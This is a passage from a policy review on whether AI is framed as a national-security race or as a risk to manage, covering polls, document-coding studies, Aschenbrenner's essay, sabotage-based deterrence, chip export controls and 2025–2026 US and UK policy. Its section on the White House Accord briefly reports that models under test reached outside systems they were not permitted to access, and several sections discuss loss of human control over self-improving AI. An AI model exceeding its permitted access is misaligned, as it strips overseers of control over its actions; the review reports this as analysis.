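| Gallup, 2025 | AI weapons, with or without another country building them | Support of 53% with, 39% without |
| Change Research, 2026 | Stricter rules, at the possible cost of China taking the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026 | Safety or innovation, with no named rival | Safety ahead by 12 points |

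Someone could hold all of these views without contradicting themselves. They might want their country to lead, but not at the expense of safety. They might also want strict rules for companies that sell chatbots and still want the army to match a rival's weapons. In terms of build, deny and limit, they would want the state to build some military systems while limiting commercial ones.

The same distinction helps to reconcile the two large international studies. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how governments should regulate AI, and found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety rules. Jungherr and colleagues asked what armies should be able to do with AI, and found that such people were slightly more favourable to its military use.

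The Change Research question gives the clearest answer on the trade-off with China, but its wording may still favour safety because losing a lead is abstract. A question that asked voters to accept stricter rules even if China then gained better weapons might produce a different majority. Describing a specific accident that the rules would prevent could push answers the other way. The results of Entman's AIDS polls depended on the wording, which is a reason for caution about treating any one of these numbers as the public's real opinion.

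### Whose opinion matters

None of these polls asked people to choose between a defence ministry and a health regulator, which would most directly test whether a frame affects who people think should take charge. The closest evidence is a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, in which 49 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the armed forces to develop AI in the public interest. Only university researchers matched that, at 50 percent, and people had less confidence in federal and state governments to manage AI. If the Pentagon had taken over a large AI programme then, it might have met less public resistance than a civilian department would have, even if no one had presented AI as a contest with a rival country.

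Voters also don't make most of these decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents with high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs to everyone else. The first group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly, and was more inclined to put governments rather than companies in charge. Senior officials mostly come from that group, so a poll of the general public may overstate how much officials value safety.

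## Text studies and essays: how AI danger is described, and the dispute over it

Few senior officials take part in framing experiments, but they publish orders, reports and speeches, and the companies and scientists who lobby them also publish their views. Several researchers have analysed these documents to find out who describes AI as a contest with an enemy, who as a hazard to manage, and who as a danger to everyone.

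### Threats and risks in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. The most common code was "security", with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457).

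| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| **Control** | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| **Regulation** | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| **Militarization** | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

"Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". People who write about rules for AI seem to be thinking of hazards, and those who write about its military uses are more likely to be thinking of an enemy.

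Government bodies differed in the same way. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, referred to China 696 times. In its report, "militarization" made up about 11 percent of all codings and "regulation" about 3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 2 percent and "regulation" 20 percent.

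Most of the scientific and technical groups wrote about risks to humanity instead. Scientists who met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of catastrophic risks to everyone and asked for international governance. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

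Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify that sentence as threat language because it mentions extinction and calls for urgent action. But it uses the word "risk" twice and names no enemy, so another coder might reasonably have called it risk language. It also compares AI to both a health danger and a military one, which makes it hard to place in either frame.

The sample has other limits. The researchers searched government websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they can't say how often officials describe AI in other ways, for example as a source of jobs. The texts ranged from one sentence to long reports, and the long ones probably supplied most of the counts. The codes are also broad. "Control" could cover export controls, arms control or a person's control over a machine.

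The commission and the executive order may differ because a security commission's job is to write about security. The president's politics may also explain part of the difference. The researchers found that most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence on this inconclusive. A document's subject matters too. "Militarization" made up 44 percent of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, even though the service has no weapons programme to defend.

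### What "safety" means in Europe, America and China

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. If *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain a term *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) the share that contain both *x* and *y*, the strength of the association is

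ln [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*x*, *y*).

The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they never appear apart. For each set of texts, the table shows the term that scores highest with "safety", or with *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security.

| Texts | Closest term | Score | Windows containing the term |
|---|---|---|---|
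| European Union | health | 0.52 | 975 |
| United States | robustness | 0.38 | 15 |
| China | stability | 0.24 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. They say the EU regulates AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that should work reliably, and China as a service that could disturb public order.

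In the American result, "robustness" seems to rank first because of a single mention. One use of a word normally falls inside 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appeared in exactly 15. The same is true of "reliability", which ranked second. The European result is much better supported, since 975 windows imply at least 65 mentions of "health", although "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law.

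The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to using a health frame, and it does limit companies by making them show that systems classed as high-risk meet its requirements before selling them. But the EU had product-safety law and inspection bodies long before the act, and its officials may have described AI as a product because they already knew how to regulate products.

Security arguments also reach regulators who used to think mainly about markets. Political scientist Daniel Mügge describes this in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023). He asks whether AI's military importance should shape all European rules for it, or whether an alliance with the United States should override Europe's own approach, and he considered the matter undecided. The EU's final AI Act left out military AI, and Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian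 Life* reports that European defence firms are already developing and deploying systems under the exemption. As at Asilomar, leaving weapons out probably made it easier to agree on safety rules.

China's central government has presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilise domestic support. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, identifies the audiences as local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and warns that the strategy could turn the country inward and damage its AI industry. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese officials worried about falling behind the United States and about what a chatbot might say to Chinese citizens. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the government responded to the second worry by regulating generative AI.

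This limit on China's own companies came from a security argument, though the aim was to protect the regime. The desire to compete favored looser rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the final rules of July 2023 dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

### How companies use the race with China

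Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that American politicians and companies use rivalry with China as an all-purpose argument against regulation. His term for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race is "Regulation Sacrifice". For example, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules.

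Much of his evidence comes from comments companies sent to the White House in March 2025 for its national AI plan. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, a rival developer, warned that American firms might have to move abroad if they could not get enough electricity.

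Companies used the argument before they had chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which followed a scandal over Facebook users' data, said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. But companies that use the argument do not always oppose oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI also asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful AI systems for dangers to national security.

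Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation published in 2026, reports that technology investors and companies funded campaigns about keeping America's lead in AI. Venture capitalists at Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran advertisements about protecting America's lead. The article also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

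Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Much of the article is based on a forthcoming paper that its author co-wrote with Transformer's editor, so it does not independently confirm the paper. However, the article does not particularly favour the foundation, reporting that it supported two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's policy of keeping advanced chips from China.

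Companies that see AI as a race with China disagree about how to win it. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. China can also serve as a bad example rather than a competitor. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who warned senators against adopting China's regulations. An IBM executive asked them for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself.

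How real the race is depends on what each side is racing towards. Many American AI companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading existing AI through the economy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article and thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

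But Abiri finds battlefield language in China too. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and a prominent computer scientist has written in the party newspaper about competition among the great powers. China could well be competing hard over chips and markets without trying to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

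### Why counting words doesn't reveal causes

A company that dislikes a bill will oppose it with whatever argument seems likely to work. Mentions of China in its filings show what its lobbyists thought would persuade officials. To show that the argument changed a law, a researcher would need reason to think the same lobbying would have failed without it.

Warning that the United States would lose the AI race was not always enough to get a law passed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI made this argument in 2025, and the House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law.

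Public documents may also not reflect what officials think. Biden's executive order is one of the clearest examples of risk language in the American sample. But two Axios reporters quoted by Transformer said their private conversations with his senior officials always "came back to China". If they were right, anyone who inferred the administration's motives from the order would have been wrong.

Describing AI as a race can accompany opposite policies. Biden's officials invoked the race when they withheld chips from China, and some of Trump's have invoked it to argue for selling American chips as widely as possible. The two groups disagreed about what winning the race would involve, partly because several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close.

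A count of what speakers say is also weak evidence of whether their audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that people will accept a threat more easily where they have no direct experience. Someone who uses a chatbot to write invoices may find it hard to see AI as a weapon, but has no experience against which to check a claim about autonomous military planning. Testing this reasonable prediction would take surveys or private records rather than more speeches.

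### Aschenbrenner's government project

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to encourage security language. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for treating AI as a national-security matter in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and that AI systems could then quickly improve themselves into superintelligence, far beyond human ability. He expects superintelligence to give whoever has it a decisive military and economic advantage, so that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

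Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "No startup can handle superintelligence." He says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry, but he makes an exception here because he thinks a private company can't protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also argues that a government has a chain of command and constitutional checks, and that a company's chief executive shouldn't command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* sets Aschenbrenner's statement about government involvement beside his call for what amounts to nationalisation.

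He argues for speed partly on safety grounds. AI might improve so fast that its developers need to stop and make sure they can still control it. He argues that a country could take six months to do that if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only two months. He wants a deal with China, but only once it is clear that the United States and its allies are going to win.

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. That is a reason to check his forecasts, though he may have invested because he already believed them.

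### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, also starts from national security but rejects a race to superintelligence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company with defence contracts. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a system that might give the rival dominance or escape everyone's control, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. If every government expects this, the threat should deter them all from trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

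This plan depends on states because companies can't credibly threaten each other's countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and make sure their own countries can manufacture chips. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond.

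The game between two states shows how likely sabotage must be for this kind of deterrence to work. With *g* at 2, *L* at 5 and *h* at 3, a state that builds alone gains 4. Suppose its rival does not build but will sabotage the project with probability *q*, and that the state loses *c* if the project is sabotaged. Building is worthwhile only if 4(1 − *q*) is more than *cq*, which means *q* must be less than 4/(4 + *c*). The threat therefore works if *q* is above one half when *c* is 4, or above one quarter when *c* is 12.

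Each government therefore has to believe that its rival would discover a secret project and could stop it. A treaty banning such projects also requires countries to be able to detect violations, but a mistaken accusation under a treaty leads to an argument, while mistaken sabotage could start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues instead that the United States could benefit from showing that it is holding back, because a rival that fears American AI might attack first, and such a war would be extremely costly even if the United States won. This is a security argument for a limit, much like the one that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

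### Does the forecast help to bring it about?

Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Sears's finding that warnings about threats to humanity tend to fail when great powers think in terms of the nation. Futerman argues that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the national-security race it forecasts by presenting it to influential readers as the only possibility. He complains that it hardly discusses a pause, and that it is pessimistic about cooperation with China but strangely optimistic that a race for superintelligence would not end in nuclear war.

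Futerman makes a good case that the race is not inevitable. He is less convincing on the alternative, because Sears's evidence comes from a small sample and uses a demanding definition of success. Futerman accepts that governments might sometimes act effectively even when a warning on behalf of humanity has failed by that definition. His view isn't wholly independent of the text studies, since Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thank him for comments on their study.

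Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. He thought the armed forces were still only slightly involved in AI. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the budget, and when Trump announced a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits. Leicht thought a government takeover would add little because private investors were already paying for progress in AI, as nobody would have done for the atomic bomb.

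Leicht gives several reasons why so many people predicted one. Established AI companies would gain protection from new competitors, and defence contractors would gain customers. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans who refuse to regulate a commercial product would agree to regulate a weapon. Others then adjust their proposals to fit what everyone seems to expect, which makes the prediction come true. He thinks that would be hard to undo, and that secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts by saying they hadn't seen the real capabilities.

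Later in 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Aschenbrenner could say the awards confirm his forecast, and Leicht could cite them as an example of forecasts bringing about what they predict. Both would expect security agencies to become more involved after 2024, so the agencies' involvement isn't evidence for one view over the other. A historian would have to find out whether officials acted because of what the models could do or because of what influential people were saying about the models.

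### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think that talk of an arms race is already lowering safety standards, including for the armed forces. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr suggested that nuclear power should kill at most about 100 people per million each year. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

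Engineers still work to numerical limits. At the strictest of four common levels for safety equipment, a system such as an emergency shutdown may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. At the least strict, it may fail up to once in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these limits with AI companies' promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", a term the companies don't quantify and often don't define. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed such terms for general tests that don't establish this. A general who hears these terms may assume that the usual engineering checks have been done.

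They blame AI safety organisations as well as companies, because they think both use the arms race and speculative fears of extinction to justify adopting AI quickly. This is a little unfair to people who have asked for development to slow down. The effect of the arms race is also hard to separate from that of ordinary commercial hurry, which could produce vague standards even without competition from China.

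Their history may also portray the Cold War too favorably. Starr's limits concerned power stations, whereas Willard Libby defended fallout from bomb tests by appealing to the arms race. But that example strengthens their main point, that people who want to win a race shouldn't decide how much danger everyone else has to accept. The point doesn't depend on their doubts about AI's abilities either, since a system that can do more damage needs a stricter limit.

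### Who else could act?

Critics of security language have to say who, if not security officials, would restrain AI. One reply to Futerman is that a pause and a humanity-wide agreement both lack political support, while security officials have the money, legal powers and access to leaders to act now. Futerman answers that pessimism about those options doesn't make the security approach less dangerous, and that ordinary governance was making some progress without it.

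Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest a middle course. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It would do this for its own security, but it would make other countries safer too. Their precedent is the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which came before the treaty banning them. This approach seems likely to work best against terrorists and accidents, which threaten rival governments alike, and less well when a government mainly fears that a rival will get ahead.

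The risk of theft is the most practical reason to involve the state. A trained model's abilities are stored in files called weights, which can be copied like any others, and few companies can keep out a foreign intelligence service alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that technical fixes won't be enough and proposes measures including national deterrence and standards that auditors can check.

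Protecting the weights would also keep them from criminals, so people who dislike the race can support doing so. But governments that protect their labs without also agreeing to limits may give themselves more reason to hurry. In the game, if a rival could steal a model as soon as it existed, a lead would be worth nothing, and a state facing a harm of 3 for a gain of 2 would not build. Good security restores the value of the lead.

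Countries may not be able to cooperate. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraint must be global and that other countries must be able to verify it, using satellite images, electricity use and records of where chips went. It concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept such checks today, but says they might if they came to see the checks as necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe. It also warns that AI companies will grow richer and more powerful and will lobby against restraint, which is a reason not to wait.

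The Baruch plan is a discouraging precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal to win first and negotiate afterwards, because it failed to win over the Soviet Union even though only the United States had the bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that a rival couldn't catch up with a country that had superintelligence and would have to accept its terms. If Chinese leaders believe that, they have a strong reason to race or to sabotage the American project before it succeeds.

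## Policy since 2021: what governments did as AI became a security matter

Governments made rules and spent money on AI while scholars and lobbyists argued over whether its development was a race. The table lists some of the main government decisions since 2021, with the argument officials gave for each.

| Date | Decision | Main argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | An American commission asks for far more spending on AI | Competition with China | Build (advice only) |
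| October 2022 | The United States stops sales of advanced AI chips to China | China's armed forces | Deny |
| October 2023 | President Biden makes AI developers report their safety tests | Risks to safety and security | Limit |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Health, safety and rights | Limit |
| October 2024 | Biden speeds up military AI but prohibits some uses | National security | Build and limit |
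| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order | American leadership | Limit removed |
| July 2025 | Trump publishes the AI Action Plan | Global dominance | Build and deny |
| November 2025 | Trump starts the Genesis Mission | Science and national security | Build |
| January 2026 | The United States reopens some chip sales to China | Keeping customers for American technology | Denial loosened |
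| 2 June 2026 | Trump invites developers to let officials test models early | Cyberattacks | Voluntary limit |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster | Advantage over adversaries | Build |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Safety and public trust | Voluntary limit |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Chinese access to computing power | Deny |

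Chip controls restrict American exporters, but they count as denial because American companies can still train any model they like at home. It is harder to decide whether a voluntary promise counts as a limit at all.

### Military spending

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. Its members warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China, and wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they didn't expect Russia or China to comply. They also proposed that only humans should authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States should seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024.

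Funding came slowly. The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI for the 2022 budget year and $1.8 billion for 2025, less than a quarter of what the commission had wanted. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but that category includes many drones, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. By then drones had transformed the war in Ukraine, and chatbots had shown what general-purpose AI could do. As with Einstein's letter of 1939, the large sums came after the warning, once the technology had proved useful.

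Trump published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. He signed three orders with it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The orders required agencies to buy only language models that were accurate and ideologically neutral, sped up data centre construction and promoted exports of American AI. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and recommended that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

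In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. He directed the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories so that AI can speed up research. The department descends from the Atomic Energy Commission and still makes American nuclear warheads, so choosing it fits the claim about security frames. But most of the research topics Trump listed were civilian, such as fusion and new materials.

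The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the clearest instruction to build AI. In it, Trump sought an AI advantage over "any and all adversaries", told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove barriers to using AI, and asked the Energy Department to apply the Genesis Mission to national security as well. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

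The memorandum replaced one Biden had signed in October 2024. The title of Biden's memorandum, quoted in full in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, combined American leadership and national security with the "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of AI. His officials also wanted faster military adoption, but their guidance prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded that guidance, although a 2024 law still sets out the nuclear policy. He did tell agencies to choose controllable systems and obey the Constitution, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses these instructions as "lip service".

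Biden and Trump both presented military AI as a security matter, but only Biden attached a list of prohibited uses. The security framing hardly changed between them, so it can't explain this difference.

### Keeping chips from China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In terms of the game between two states, he was arguing that *L*, the value of a lead, was large. Three weeks later the Commerce Department stopped exports to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

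The Commerce Department's 2022 rule on exporting advanced chips to China covered only chips that were fast at both calculation and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its leading chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange criterion, so Nvidia designed the H20, which does fewer calculations per second than those chips. The government restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, but allowed sales again that summer.

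In January 2026 the department began to consider sales of the H200 case by case. By the government's measure of processing performance, the H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20. The administration that loosened the controls also talked often about beating China, so presenting AI as a race did not settle how tightly to restrict chip sales to China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, since a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia hasn't gone to China, even if all its users are in China. The government closed part of this gap on 19 November by requiring exporters to get licenses for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation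 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

If that is right, the controls slow China down. They have also given China a reason to build its own supply of chips. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips.

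Of the three outcomes, denial most clearly depends on having a rival. Someone who sees AI mainly as a hazard has little reason to want China to have slower chips, and might even want Chinese developers to have better safety tools. But the original claim contrasts only building with limiting.

### Renaming the safety institutes

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Both changed the name in 2025.

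Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected to the loss of work on bias, which can affect who gets a job or a loan.

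Research on losing control of AI continued after the change. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, a problem that doesn't involve an enemy. Its researchers also kept studying how chatbots persuade people. The security heading covered both subjects but apparently not discrimination.

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name without the word "security". Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he told the centre to concentrate on security problems such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to examine foreign AI for hidden weaknesses, and to oppose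 burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and much easier for attackers to hijack.

The American centre lost most of its language about safety and fairness, and the British institute lost one area of research. But neither had ever been able to stop a company from releasing a model, so treating AI as a security matter did not take that power from them. The change affected which harms officials studied more than whether anyone built or limited AI.

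### Early access for the government

Biden's executive order of October 2023 went beyond voluntary testing by requiring AI companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. This modest requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

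In 2026 the risk of hacking revived the idea of testing models before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in common software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Anthropic delayed general release and shared a preview with organisations that could repair the weaknesses. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting other developers to do something similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

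The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows.

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides which models have advanced hacking abilities, using a classified test.
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.
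- Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that banks or power companies, for example, can repair their systems early.
- Nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

Here the responsible institution did change with the frame. A civilian standards agency had led model testing under Biden, but for this purpose Trump gave the main decision to an intelligence agency. Secrecy followed, as securitization theory would predict. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that a company could decline to take part but could not see or contest the test that gave it the label. Hickok (2026) criticised the order's gaps in transparency and accountability, but did not object to better cyber defence itself.

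An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump refused to sign that draft in May, hours before the planned ceremony, saying "We're leading China" and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. His adviser David Sacks later welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

Concern about hackers led to a small limit, which was then reduced because of concern about China. Both are national-security arguments, but slowness is the main danger only in the second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order (Fortune, 2026), which is unsurprising because it required little of them.

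### The White House Accord

Over the following months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems they should not have been able to access. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects these incidents with the agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that the "super intelligence" in the title is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.

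Under the accord, each company puts controls on its models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outsider checks again, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone. This is more like how American companies check their accounts than like arms control.

On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists an internal team, an outside auditor and a published plan for controls as due by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

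In the accord, the government that calls AI a security imperative has obtained promises of restraint, which could count against the claim that security framing leads to building. But the accord's wording hardly fits a security frame and is closer to riskification. In the passages that Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes, the signatories write about developing AI safely and earning the trust of "customers and the public", and they don't mention a rival.

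The institution in charge looks more like a security body. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the group overseeing AI policy, and that the defence secretary is a member. But Clayton used to run the agency that regulates American stock markets, so a regulator's habits may still matter. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carries a report that the group is meant to prevent too much regulation as well as study risks.

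It is unclear whether the accord limits anything. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, but he created no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. The FTC can already act against a company that deceives its customers, so a company that boasts of its audits and then skips them might face a case.

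Security language wasn't necessary for this kind of promise either. In July 2023 seven companies gave Biden similar voluntary commitments, including outside testing. The accord therefore shows at most that an administration strongly framing AI as a security matter can accept light, voluntary restraint. An auditor's report that stopped a release would be much stronger evidence.

### A British appeal on behalf of humanity

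On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

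This is a macrosecuritizing move, but it doesn't yet restrict anything. His government also seems to want international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could pass a law on its own, so seeking a global agreement first may delay restrictions on companies there. But Britain hosts only a small part of the industry, and a British law would do little to restrain American or Chinese developers.

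### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the company's attempt to limit what the government could do with its AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but it still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

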